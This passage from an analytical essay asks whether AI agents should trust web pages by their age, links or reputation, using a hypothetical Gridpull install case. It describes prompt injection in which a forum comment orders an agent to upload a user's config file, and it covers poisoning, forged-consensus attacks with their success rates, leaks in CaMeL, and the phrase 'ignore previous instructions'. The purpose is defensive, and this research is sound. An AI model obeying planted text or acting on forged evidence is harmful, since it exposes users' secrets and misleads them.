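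Package managers also have an advantage that agents often lack, since last month's version of a package usually still works. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a seven-day rule that blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković checked were all ordinary releases, so the rule was mostly delaying harmless software, but programmers could normally keep using the previous version. An agent that set aside the week-old blog post in the Gridpull case would have no safe command to fall back on.

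### Popular packages and obscure pages

Age is evidence of safety only if someone was checking and could act on what they found. Popular packages meet both conditions. Packagist describes automated systems that react to a new release within seconds, including security scanners that download and analyse the code. If a scanner finds malware, the registry can remove it for everybody. A release that is still available after a week is more likely to be safe, because many bad releases are removed sooner.

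A package's age is weaker evidence of its safety when few people use it. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI, the main Python registry, from March 2021 to November 2024. People downloaded it 37,100 times.

Honest mistakes last even longer. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the release of the first version with a security flaw and the publication of that flaw. The flaws were in public code, often in packages that many other programs relied on. That delay is a better guide than the malware figures to how long an outdated or mistaken claim might last on a web page, since few people are paid to look for such errors.

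Most web pages have no scanners checking them and no registry that can take them down. A reader who spots a lie can usually only complain to the page's owner, who may have written it. The year-old archive copies that Khodayari and colleagues checked show that planted instructions can last.

An agent that uses age as evidence of scrutiny should therefore look for signs that people have examined the text, such as later edits around it or replies on a site where readers correct each other. The original answers in the Gridpull forum thread have been open to correction since 2017, compared with one day for yesterday's comment. The manual is older than both, but its readers had nowhere to point out that the helper package is gone.

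## The case for giving no retrieved text authority, whatever its source

A user and the developer who built her agent may direct it, but whoever wrote a web page may not, however old or respected the page is. For example, nobody at a laboratory has the right to give orders to the agent, however long the laboratory's manual has been online. People who hold this view therefore think that links and age are irrelevant when a page contains an instruction.

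Offices work in a similar way. Suppose a respected supplier writes to a company's accounts clerk and asks for payment into a new bank account. The supplier's good name makes the letter more likely to be honest, but it doesn't give the supplier authority over the clerk, who still needs approval from someone in the company.

On this view, an agent should never obey instructions in retrieved text, however reputable the source. If reputation counted, developers would have to decide how much of it a stranger needs before the agent obeys, and attackers would then have a threshold to aim for. A flat rule avoids setting one. It also lets the agent in the forum thread correctly ignore the order to upload a file without first finding out that the comment is a day old. The rule is easier to apply, too, because the agent's software can establish with certainty that a text came from a web page but often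 has little other information about it.

Models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from, so Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. The agent in the Gridpull case has all three. A good reputation makes an attack through any one page less likely, but the agent needs to read only one malicious passage to leak the user's passwords.

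### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies have written a version of the rule into the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the core of the Spec is a "chain of command", which gives each instruction a level of authority so that the model can settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels in force since September 2025, from highest to lowest, as root (rules that nobody can override in a conversation), system, developer, user and guideline. Web pages and other tool results have no level of their own.

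Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the original rule, under which the model should assume that quoted passages, file attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and should treat any instructions in them as information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives this text no authority by default, but OpenAI added an exception in October 2025. A model may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. If a user asks an agent to install Gridpull, for example, the agent could follow a manual's instruction to install a helper package first.

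The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new version does list manipulation by third parties as a source of risk separate from harmful instructions by users and developers. OpenAI also moved the principle about controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it.

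Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgement and less on fixed rules, but its position on instructions is much the same. Claude should act on instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build products on Claude, and users, and treat instructions in documents, search results or tool outputs only as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note their presence and decide what to do based on what the user has asked for.

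Anthropic also says that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. So the quality of a source may affect what Claude believes, although no source on the web has the authority to give it orders. OpenAI's rule allows the same approach, since calling an instruction "information" leaves open how reliable the information is. Neither company's rule about orders determines whether an agent should count an old or well-linked page as reliable.

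### From training to enforcement

Developers train models to prioritize higher-level instructions, a method known as the instruction hierarchy. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October 2026 figures for the model, which were 99.99% robustness against direct attacks on the hierarchy and 97.13% against instructions planted in outside content. If these are the shares of attacks that the model resisted, about one planted instruction in 35 still worked.

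A success rate of one in 35 is probably a great improvement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which about one in four attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded, though the tests were different. But one in 35 is not very reassuring when an attacker can put the same text on thousands of pages.

Many security researchers therefore want the software around the model to enforce the rule. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) dismiss inspecting each text for signs of an attack as an arms race in which every new detector invites a new way around it. They prefer to classify text by its source. They call this "provenance", but the software only has to know whether a text came from a trusted source, such as the user, or an untrusted one, such as the web. It doesn't have to know who wrote the text or who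 has handled it since.

An agent can use retrieved text without giving it authority by dividing the work between two models, which Willison calls the dual-LLM pattern. A planning model decides which tools to use but never reads untrusted text. A reading model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools, and can only return values such as a name or a price.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program before either model has read a web page. For Gridpull, the program might search for a suitable tool, have the reading model extract an installation command from the results, and run that command. The forum comment can't add an upload to this program, because the planning model never saw the comment. The attacker can still try to change which command the reading model returns,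 so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before a tool uses it.

### How the labels work

Tracking values in this way is called information-flow control. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, around it. Their examples use two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value can have either mark, both or neither, and a value computed from several others gets all of their marks.

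In the Gridpull case, an installation command from a web page is marked U and the user's configuration file is marked S. A message that combines text from the page and the file is marked with both letters. The programmer can then build a check into each tool. The tool that sends data to other machines might reject anything marked S, and the tool that runs commands might reject anything marked U.

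The agent's conversation with the model also takes on the marks of everything the agent puts into it. If the agent pastes a web page into its main conversation, whatever the model writes afterwards gets a U, including the next step of its plan. To avoid this, the agent can "fork" the conversation by making a temporary copy, reading the page there, extracting an answer marked U, and discarding the copy. The main conversation stays free of the U, so the agent can keep planning in it. With forks, a programmer can separate planning from reading as CaMeL does, or more loosely if the task needs it.

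Garby and colleagues proved a "noninterference" theorem for every program in this language, including agents that write new code and run it. Imagine two runs of an agent that differ only in their untrusted text. In one run the forum comment is there, and in the other it is not. Models choose their words partly at random, so the results might differ anyway, and the theorem is therefore about probabilities. Roughly, if d and d′ are the two versions of the untrusted text, and y is any result that has no U on it, then

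P(y given d) = P(y given d′).

The comment can't make any unmarked result more or less likely. The one standard exception to this guarantee is that an observer might still learn something from whether a run finishes.

A programmer sometimes needs to remove a U on purpose, perhaps after the user has read and approved a command. Garby and colleagues proved that removing a U this way does not weaken the protection of secrets. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The proofs cover the program that calls the model, so the guarantee applies to the working agent as well as to a description of it.

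Such care is worthwhile because informal tracking is easy to get wrong. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks in it. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction to reveal whether a customer is rich. CaMeL blocks the obvious program, which sends an email if the bank balance is high, because the decision to send depends on a secret. But the attacker can write a program that starts by assuming the customer is rich and, if the balance is high, skips the step that would change that assumption. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it, so when the step is skipped, the variable stays unmarked and the email goes out.

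The other leak occurs because CaMeL tries again after its policy blocks a program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and the outcome then reveals one yes-or-no fact about it. Nothing tracks the loop that makes the retries, so an attacker can repeat this to extract the whole secret.

### Following a value back to its source

CaMeL and LLMbda depend on people writing good policies in advance. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) tries to learn an agent's limits from its earlier, legitimate runs. For every tool call, the software records where each argument came from and whether the agent copied it, derived it from something else or generated it. Linking these records produces a graph that traces each action to its sources.

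Suppose an agent reads an email from a stranger asking it to send the quarterly report to Dana. The agent looks up Dana in the user's address book and sends the report to the address it finds. Sequeira and Iqbal class an address book as a trusted source and incoming email as an untrusted one. If the software checked only the last step, it would find an address from a trusted source. Following the graph back one more step shows that the name came from the stranger's email. Each additional step between an untrusted text and an action can make the text's influence harder to see.

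Agent-Sentry uses the graph in up to three checks. A classifier compares the proposed action with past runs and allows it, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. An ambiguous action can go ahead if its sensitive arguments are on a list of known values and came from trusted sources. If not, a language model compares the action with the user's request and decides. The agent itself reports where its arguments came from, and an agent under attack could report wrongly. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these reports aren't fully trustworthy on their own.

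*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the user, or the business that deployed the agent, to authorise the operation and its target. Outside text may supply other details. For example, if a user wants an invoice paid into account B but the invoice contains a line redirecting the money to account C, the agent may take the amount from the invoice but not the recipient. Anything the agent writes after reading the invoice, including its reasoning, also counts as outside text, so an attacker can't gain authority by getting the agent to repeat an instruction.

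PROVISO learns from the outcomes of past decisions rather than applying this rule mechanically, and it compares the proposed action with an alternative such as refusing. If p is the probability that an action is unsafe, allowing it is right with probability 1 − p and refusing it is right with probability p. The advantage of refusing is the difference, 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half. Yan and colleagues then choose the actual threshold on separate data, according to how they want to balance blocked attacks against blocked work.

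### What the protection costs

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks in which some of the text contains planted instructions. On its banking tasks, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks switched off. CaMeL completes half as many with them on.

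The two successful attacks needn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that values are marked correctly, not that a programmer's policy refuses every harmful value marked U. A policy strict enough to refuse them all would let the agent do little.

Sequeira and Iqbal mention a worse result from another benchmark, AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed 0% of the open-ended tasks. They are promoting a rival system, but the figure comes from AgentDyn, and such tasks could plausibly defeat a planner that can't read retrieved text. In the Gridpull case, the planning model would have to write its program without having read the manual, which calls for a helper package.

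Agent-Sentry requires less of a trade-off between security and usefulness. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it blocked 94.3% of the planted instructions that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. But Sequeira and Iqbal designed it for agents with a particular job, such as handling email, and excluded general-purpose assistants. An agent that reads the open web for all sorts of users gives Agent-Sentry a much less regular history to learn from.

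Yan and colleagues report that no published defence they tested beat PROVISO on both security and usefulness in any of four tasks, which included resisting planted instructions and detecting malicious add-ons. Syed and colleagues point out that defences that act at different points are not directly comparable, so ranking the systems against each other would be a mistake. Still, strict separation seems to reduce usefulness only a little when the user can state the task fully in advance, but a great deal when the task depends on what the agent reads.

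### When the user hands over authority

A user can also give a page some of her authority. If she tells her agent to follow a recipe, the agent has to carry out the recipe's instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its definition of a secure agent. Every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, but if she has delegated trust to outside text, the agent may act on that text within the scope she set.

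A narrow scope keeps this reasonably safe, since a request to install software doesn't authorise sending files anywhere. The hard cases are instructions disguised as steps in the installation, such as a false claim that the installer won't work until the user registers her configuration file. PROVISO's rule helps here because the user never authorised the recipient.

The view that retrieved text has no authority is harder to apply when a user asks an agent to install software without naming a page to follow, because the agent must choose whose installation command to run. A defender of this view can reply that all the authority still comes from the user, and that the agent is only forming a belief about which page is right. That is correct, but the belief determines which stranger's command runs on the user's laptop. A page's reputation may therefore determine whether the agent follows it,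 even though reputation gives the page no authority.

People already delegate authority on a large scale when they install "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. Qu and colleagues describe a campaign in which attackers planted more than 1,000 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public collection for the OpenClaw agent, to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. They also cite an audit of 42,447 skills that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A rule against obeying unauthorised text does not protect someone who has installed a malicious skill, because they authorised it by installing it.

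Qu and colleagues would confine each skill or program to its declared purpose, so that an image generator, for example, couldn't read the user's login keys. This would also limit the damage from a bad Gridpull package. None of the defences for general agents that they reviewed confines tools this way, because all were designed on the assumption that the tools are trustworthy.

### Claims that contain no order

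The page on Gridpull's old domain is a more basic problem for the strict view because it contains no instruction to refuse. CaMeL's planner can stay completely isolated from that page while its reading model returns the name of the buyer's package. PROVISO's rule would also allow the name, because the user authorised installing Gridpull and outside text may supply the details.

Channel labels don't help the agent choose either, because they record how a text arrived, not who wrote it. The manual, the blog post, the forum thread and the resold page all came through the web tool, so they all get a U. If the agent must refuse every command marked U, the user gets no software. If it may accept them, it has no basis for choosing the right package over the buyer's. The agent could show the user the commands and let her choose, but she would need the same evidence about the sources that the agent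 lacked.

Labels can also make text seem more trustworthy than it is. If the user copies a paragraph from a website into her request, the software labels it as hers, even though a stranger wrote it. An address book that a security system classes as a trusted source may still contain names and addresses that strangers supplied.

Designers of these systems know that lies are a separate problem. Sequeira and Iqbal explicitly exclude attacks that change only what the agent tells the user, such as a wrong summary or a link to a scam site, because there is no tool call to block. Qu and colleagues give CaMeL full marks for controlling planted instructions and protected data, but none for protecting the agent's judgement. In their example, an agent that reviews scientific papers scores a submission too highly because it includes a claim that leading experts consider it the best work in its field.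 The agent makes this mistake without taking any forbidden action.

They define the missing protection with a formula. If q is the user's question, d is the text the agent has to read, and J(q, d) is its decision, then adding irrelevant text δ should change nothing:

J(q, d with δ added) = J(q, d).

Text counts as irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer that a correct reasoner would give. This condition works well for boasting in a scientific paper, but it is unclear how it applies to a plain lie. A reasoner who already knew which Gridpull package was official would ignore the altered sentence on the resold page, but one who had only the page would have every reason to believe it. An agent usually has only the page, so to meet the condition it would have to find out whether the sentence is true, which it can't do by following a rule about labels.

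Schlichtkrull argues that agents must check claims against outside evidence and assess their sources. He compares this work to automated fact-checking, an established task in language research, and proposes giving agents fact-checking tools to defend themselves and their users.

None of this requires the agent to follow instructions from a reputable page. An agent could refuse to upload the configuration file because a forum comment has no authority, and separately check the "official" package name before installing anything. It might look for the name in the project's current code repository, check the package registry for its publisher, and compare the resold page with an archived copy from before the sale. The blogger's new command would pass the first two checks, even though the post is a week old and has no reputation.

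## The case that age and reputation can be bought, borrowed or forged

With one payment, the buyer of Gridpull's old domain got its registration date and the links that hundreds of programmers had made to it. Sceptics about trust signals expect many more such purchases if agents begin to favour old and well-linked pages. Something similar happened with search engines. People started selling links once links raised a page's rank, and Google's policies still list paid links as the first example of link spam.

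Sceptics argue that planted text looks new and poorly connected mostly because attackers have had little reason to disguise it. An attacker who wants a page to look more reputable can buy a site with a history, borrow space on someone else's site, or forge evidence of the page's age and reputation.

### Buying a history

Domain names are leased. If the holder stops paying, anyone can take over the name, and existing links from other sites will lead to the new holder's pages.

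Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how cheaply someone could exploit this in ten datasets used to train image models. Such a dataset is usually a list of web addresses with a caption or label for each picture, and users have to download the pictures from those addresses. If a domain on the list has expired, its new owner can put a different picture under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because people who download from the list later see different pictures from the ones its compilers saw.

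For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the pictures in each dataset. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of one dataset in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, all from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The model then misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

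Older datasets were easier to poison. In a 2010 dataset of faces, 6.48% of the pictures were on expired domains, compared with 0.09% to 0.24% in three datasets from 2023. This weakens the case for agents trusting old pages, since the longer a page has been accumulating links, the more chances its domain has had to change owners.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks of this kind and found none. In a dataset of about three million pictures, only one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was showing advertisements.

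Their main defence is to publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, with each address, so that a downloader can tell whether the file has changed. Comparing the resold Gridpull page with an archived copy works on the same principle. But honest pages change too. Within about five months of one dataset's release, 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one altered picture, and none of the few thousand domains the researchers examined looked malicious. An agent can use a change to find which sentence to check, but the change is only weak evidence that the sentence is an attack.

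Infoblox, a company that monitors domains for security threats, counts about 50,400 lapsed domains registered again each day, nearly a fifth of all daily registrations under generic endings such as .com. The buyer of a lapsed domain usually gets the existing links to it, but its official creation date resets. An agent could detect the re-registration if an archive held copies of the site from before that date. But this test would sometimes wrongly flag domains that had not changed hands. Carlini and colleagues found two domains that seemed to have new owners but had lapsed and gone back to the old ones.

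An attacker can also register a domain and leave it idle until it looks old. In 2021 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that 3.8% of such "strategically aged" domains were malicious, compared with 1.27% of newly registered ones. A rule favouring any domain over a certain age would have favoured some of these malicious domains. The comparison covers only domains held in reserve, so it doesn't show that old sites in general are more dangerous than new ones.

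Most attackers still don't wait long for a domain to age. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined 1.52 million domains that security tools had flagged. Among those it attributes to attackers, the median age at first detection was 60 days, and nine in ten were no more than 403 days old. These figures make age look like a better signal than it is, because the study classed every domain at least three years old separately, as a hijacked legitimate site. About 159,000 domains, one in ten of the total, were that old. The study acknowledges that attackers may have deliberately aged some of them. An agent that trusted three-year-old domains would have trusted all 159,000.

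Age may reveal even less about false claims. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset for warning readers about online misinformation, covers 2,672 domains. The median age was 14 years among those with an available registration date. Only two of the 2,672 domains were on Google's list of malware and phishing sites. This is weak evidence because the median covers the whole dataset, not just its least credible sites.

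### Borrowing a respected site

Someone who doesn't want to buy a site can publish on somebody else's. Search marketers call this "parasite SEO", and it works because search engines extend a site's reputation to its pages. Google says it generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its domain.

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced policies against site reputation abuse and the misuse of expired domains, both of which Google had seen become more popular. Its examples include payday loan reviews on an educational site and casino pages on a former elementary school's domain. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns site owners that moving the offending pages to another established site may break the rule again, while moving them to a new domain with no reputation is far less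 likely to. The pages can stay the same because Google objects to the borrowed reputation.

Publishers complained that Google was punishing ordinary sponsored articles, and the European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, reports that Google stopped applying these manual penalties to results shown in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein on 30 August 2026. Google may now treat the pages in those results as separate from the main domain and rank them on their own merits. An agent could reasonably do the same with any page that its host didn't write or edit, giving the page no credit for the host's reputation but not assuming that it is bad.

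Google's rule doesn't apply to forums and comment sections, where people are supposed to post on a site they don't own. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested what an attacker could do there. They gave three open-source agents that write research reports 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or choosing antivirus software. The agents kept finding the same few Reddit threads and other public pages, however the question was worded.

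For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that came up most often and added about 13 words recommending a made-up business to its search snippet. They did this by intercepting the search results, so no false text went onto the live web. The altered snippet reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs. When it did, the agent named the business in its report 38% to 51% of the time. In a version with entire Reddit threads, the planted text was less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, and they still named the business in their reports 30% to 53% of the time.

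The agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, and a moderator might have deleted a real comment before any agent saw it. But after Zhang and colleagues released a draft, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already using this attack on them. In a simulation based on questions from such communities, one report in ten recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

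Ignoring every page that users can edit would block this route. One of the three agents scored 4.26 out of 5 for quality with such pages blocked and 4.30 with them allowed, although Zhang and colleagues doubt that their measure captures the loss of first-hand advice. Commercial agents already seem to differ a lot in how often they cite user-written pages, which supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's.

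Text can also stay on a respected site for years without anyone checking it properly. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undiscovered on the Chinese Wikipedia for more than a decade. Even text that editors catch may survive in an archive. Wikipedia copies all its articles on a published schedule, and Carlini and colleagues showed that someone could time a false edit to enter the copy before editors removed it. The archive would then hold a correct first-seen date for a sentence that editors had rejected within minutes.

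### Forging authority and agreement

Forging age and reputation is cheaper than buying or borrowing them when an agent relies on information on the page itself. The page's owner can type in any date, a professor's name or the address of an institute that doesn't exist.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, compared several kinds of forgery using a test called SearchGEO. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each asking for a recommendation, such as a good password manager. An agent searched for an answer and received up to ten results, most of them real. In the attacks, planted pages replaced the first result or the first three, and an attack succeeded if the agent recommended the attacker's fictional brand. Each of 13 models answered every question once without an attack and once under each of six attack conditions,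 for a total of 308 cases per model.

| Attack condition | What the attacker planted | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | An order to the agent in parts of the page that people can't see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claim | False evidence in the same hidden places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A false claim in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
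| Forged authority | One page from an apparent institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| False consensus | Three pages of different kinds that agree and don't mention each other | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Authority and citation chain | An apparent authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The models almost never followed hidden instructions, perhaps because developers have trained them to resist these, but they were much worse at resisting invented evidence. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded in 2.3% of cases, while invented evidence hidden in the same places succeeded in 18.2%.

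The choice of model mattered at least as much as the type of attack. Across all six conditions, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet identified some results as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little and probably relied on its training data, which works for password managers but not for a product missing from that data. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 made-up add-ons for AI agents after three planted pages recommended them. Claude Sonnet accepted none, though it also rejected legitimate software in a related test.

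These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The averages also depend on which subjects were tested. The citation chain succeeded 65.7% of the time on questions about consumer technology, the closest of the four subjects to the Gridpull case, but 18.2% on finance.

In 15.0% of the chain attacks that failed to get the brand recommended, the agent's answer still moved noticeably towards what the attacker wanted.

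Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt that instructed models to rank sources by quality, confirm claims with two or three independent sources, and treat web text as possibly hostile. The prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash. Asking for three sources is unlikely to help much if the attacker has written three and the model can't detect that they are related.

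SearchGEO overstates one part of the danger because it guarantees that the agent finds the planted pages, whereas a real attacker has to get them into the search results. It also doesn't directly test first-seen dates, registration records or links, because the agents received only each result's address, title, snippet and text. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled no established domains, and they gave the fake institutions fictional addresses. A real attacker in that position would have no archived history and no links from reputable sites. The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting a page's own claims of authority, but much weaker evidence against trusting signals that other parties record.

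### What a chain of sources is worth

Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash to see why several planted pages worked better than one. With false consensus, where each planted page appeared to come from a different source, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single institution's page two or three times made almost no difference, and neither did the planted pages' position in the results, so the model was responding to the number of apparently different sources.

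Trusting a claim more because several pages repeat it is sensible if the sources are independent. Suppose a page is four times as likely to call a package official if it is official than if it isn't. Three pages by people who checked independently would multiply the odds that the package is official by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If one honest person wrote all three, the second and third pages add nothing, so the odds are multiplied only by 4. If an attacker wrote them, the pages provide no evidence, because the attacker would write the same thing whether or not the package was official.

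An agent that uses a chain of authorship therefore has to count the people behind the pages rather than the pages themselves. In the citation chain, the review and the forum post both lead back to the fake authority, so an agent could have used the citations to trace the whole case to one page. Most of the models were still more likely to accept the claim from the chain than from three pages with no visible connection.

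Attackers can make the connections between fake pages harder to see. The fake pages in SearchGEO originally had clustered publication dates, reused author names and repeated phrases, which the researchers removed by hand to make the test fair. Real attackers may be less careful, so these patterns are worth looking for, but an attacker can remove them all by editing the pages. Attackers have less control over when archives and registries first recorded the pages. If three supposedly independent sources all appeared in the same week, an agent has some reason to count them as one.

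TrustRank would also have resisted this forgery, because planted pages that link only to each other score zero. The attacker would need to buy or borrow a link from a reputable site. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a larger test of the same idea, in which attackers progress from isolated fake pages to groups of pages that cite each other. The test mixes 770 planted pages with 72,039 clean ones.

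### When one page is enough

A single page can also mislead an agent that finds little else on the subject. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* describes tests of two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 very hard research questions. For each question, the researchers generated a page supporting a particular wrong answer. One such page says Google bought Instagram, then attributes Instagram's success to Facebook's advertising strategy.

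When the researchers inserted the page directly into the search results, the models gave the planted answer about 80% of the time, almost regardless of which of the first five searches returned the page. They then mixed one planted page per question into more than 100,000 ordinary pages and let the agents search the collection. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. Less specific pages, each supporting just one fact from a question, were nearly as effective, at 18.5%.

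After reading a planted page, the models searched less and reported more confidence in their answers. They often tried to confirm the page's claim, found nothing to support it, and gave the answer anyway. An agent that checks a source's history only when its confidence is low would therefore tend to skip the check when it was most needed.

These rates are probably higher than they would be with everyday questions and current models. The larger model could answer only about a fifth of the questions even without planted pages, so there was often no right answer to compete with the wrong one. The researchers also generated the planted pages from the questions, which made them easy for a keyword search tool to find. But agents do get asked about obscure subjects, where honest pages may also have few links and no reputation.

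### Claims in a domain name

Some forgeries are only a word or two long. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) asked five open models whether to raise an alert about domain names that imitated 64 real brands. Each name contained a misspelled brand, and some also contained a claim such as "not-phishing" or "official". For comparison, the researchers used harmless terms of the same length, such as "not-archived". They collected 622,080 judgments.

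In one setting, where the prompt supplied the brand's real domain for comparison, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 90.2% of domain names with harmless terms but only 44.8% of those that denied wrongdoing. In a setting without the real domain, words such as "official" raised the same model's alert rate from 32.3% to 98.0%. Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to either kind of claim when given the real domain.

Anyone can put "official" in a domain name, so the word shouldn't make an agent more trusting. It doesn't prove deception either, since honest owners can use it too. The models tested were given only the names and, in some settings, the brand or its real domain, and none was a leading model. Still, the size and even the direction of the effect varied with the model and the prompt's wording, so a developer can't assume a model will treat such claims sensibly without testing it.

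### What a signal costs the attacker

Defenders of trust signals reply that a signal is useful if faking it costs more than the attacker expects to gain. Say that n agents read a planted page, a share s of them do what the attacker wants, each success is worth g dollars, and making the page look trustworthy costs C dollars. Then the attack pays if

n × s × g > C.

The fake Python documentation page that asked agents for $3 is an example of a mass attack. If real agents paid as often as the models in Zscaler's test (four of 26), the attacker would earn an average of about 46 cents per agent that read the page. The $60 a year that bought part of a dataset is a high estimate for the price of one expired domain. Even at that price, the attacker would recover the cost after 130 agents had read the page.

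An attacker who pays $60 for a domain needs about 130 readers to break even. That isn't many if the page stays up for months, but mass attackers tend to lose their sites quickly. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domains registered for abuse, points out that a domain has to stay up for the attacker to profit from it. Defenders usually deal with a phishing site within a day of its appearance on a blocklist. An attacker who went through 1,000 domains would spend $60,000 and need 130,000 readers to break even, while someone using free hosting would spend almost nothing. Requiring a modest age or number of links could therefore make many petty attacks unprofitable.

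It would do much less to protect one valuable target. Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on domains to deceive a single company's agent. At the citation chain's average success rate of 37.2%, the attack pays if success is worth more than about $2,700. The chain deceived GPT-5.4-mini once in 44 attempts, and at that rate success would have to be worth more than $44,000. If the agent also had only a one-in-ten chance of finding the planted pages (an invented figure), the threshold would be $440,000. Access to a defence contractor's network could be worth more than that to a foreign government.

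Such attackers are also willing to let a domain age before using it. Unit 42 describes a campaign whose operators registered their malware's control domain years before they used it heavily. Unit 42 notes that domains registered in advance sometimes take longer to detect because they have built up a reputation as harmless.

For both kinds of attacker, C is the price of the cheapest disguise the agent will accept. A rule favouring old domains might add $60 to the cost of a new site but nothing to the cost of a comment on an old forum. Chen and colleagues point out that false consensus is also cheap to create, because the attacker needs only a few pages on ordinary domains, while the defender has to recheck the sources for every question.

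The buyer of Gridpull's old domain would find some checks much harder to pass than others. He could pass a check of the domain's age or links without spending any more, because he has already paid for both. If the agent compared the page with archived copies, he couldn't change the old ones, so he would have to wait for the altered sentence to build up its own history, and one of Gridpull's developers might notice it in the meantime. If the agent checked the package registry to see who published the "official" package, he would have to break into the developers' account, which he may not be able to do with money alone.

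## How much age and standing reveal, and what false suspicion costs

Making attackers buy old domains or wait for their pages to age is worthwhile only if checking age helps agents. How much it helps depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of retrieved pages that carry planted text. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a sign, such as newness, is among planted pages than among ordinary ones. Researchers now have rough base rates for planted instructions but not for planted lies, and the likelihood ratio for age is still a guess.

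### How rare planted instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases by taking examples such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and swapping in other verbs and nouns. Software found these phrases in 27,860 places across 1.2 billion addresses. Many matches were in tutorials or articles about the attack, so two reviewers sorted through them, often in groups of near-identical matches, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

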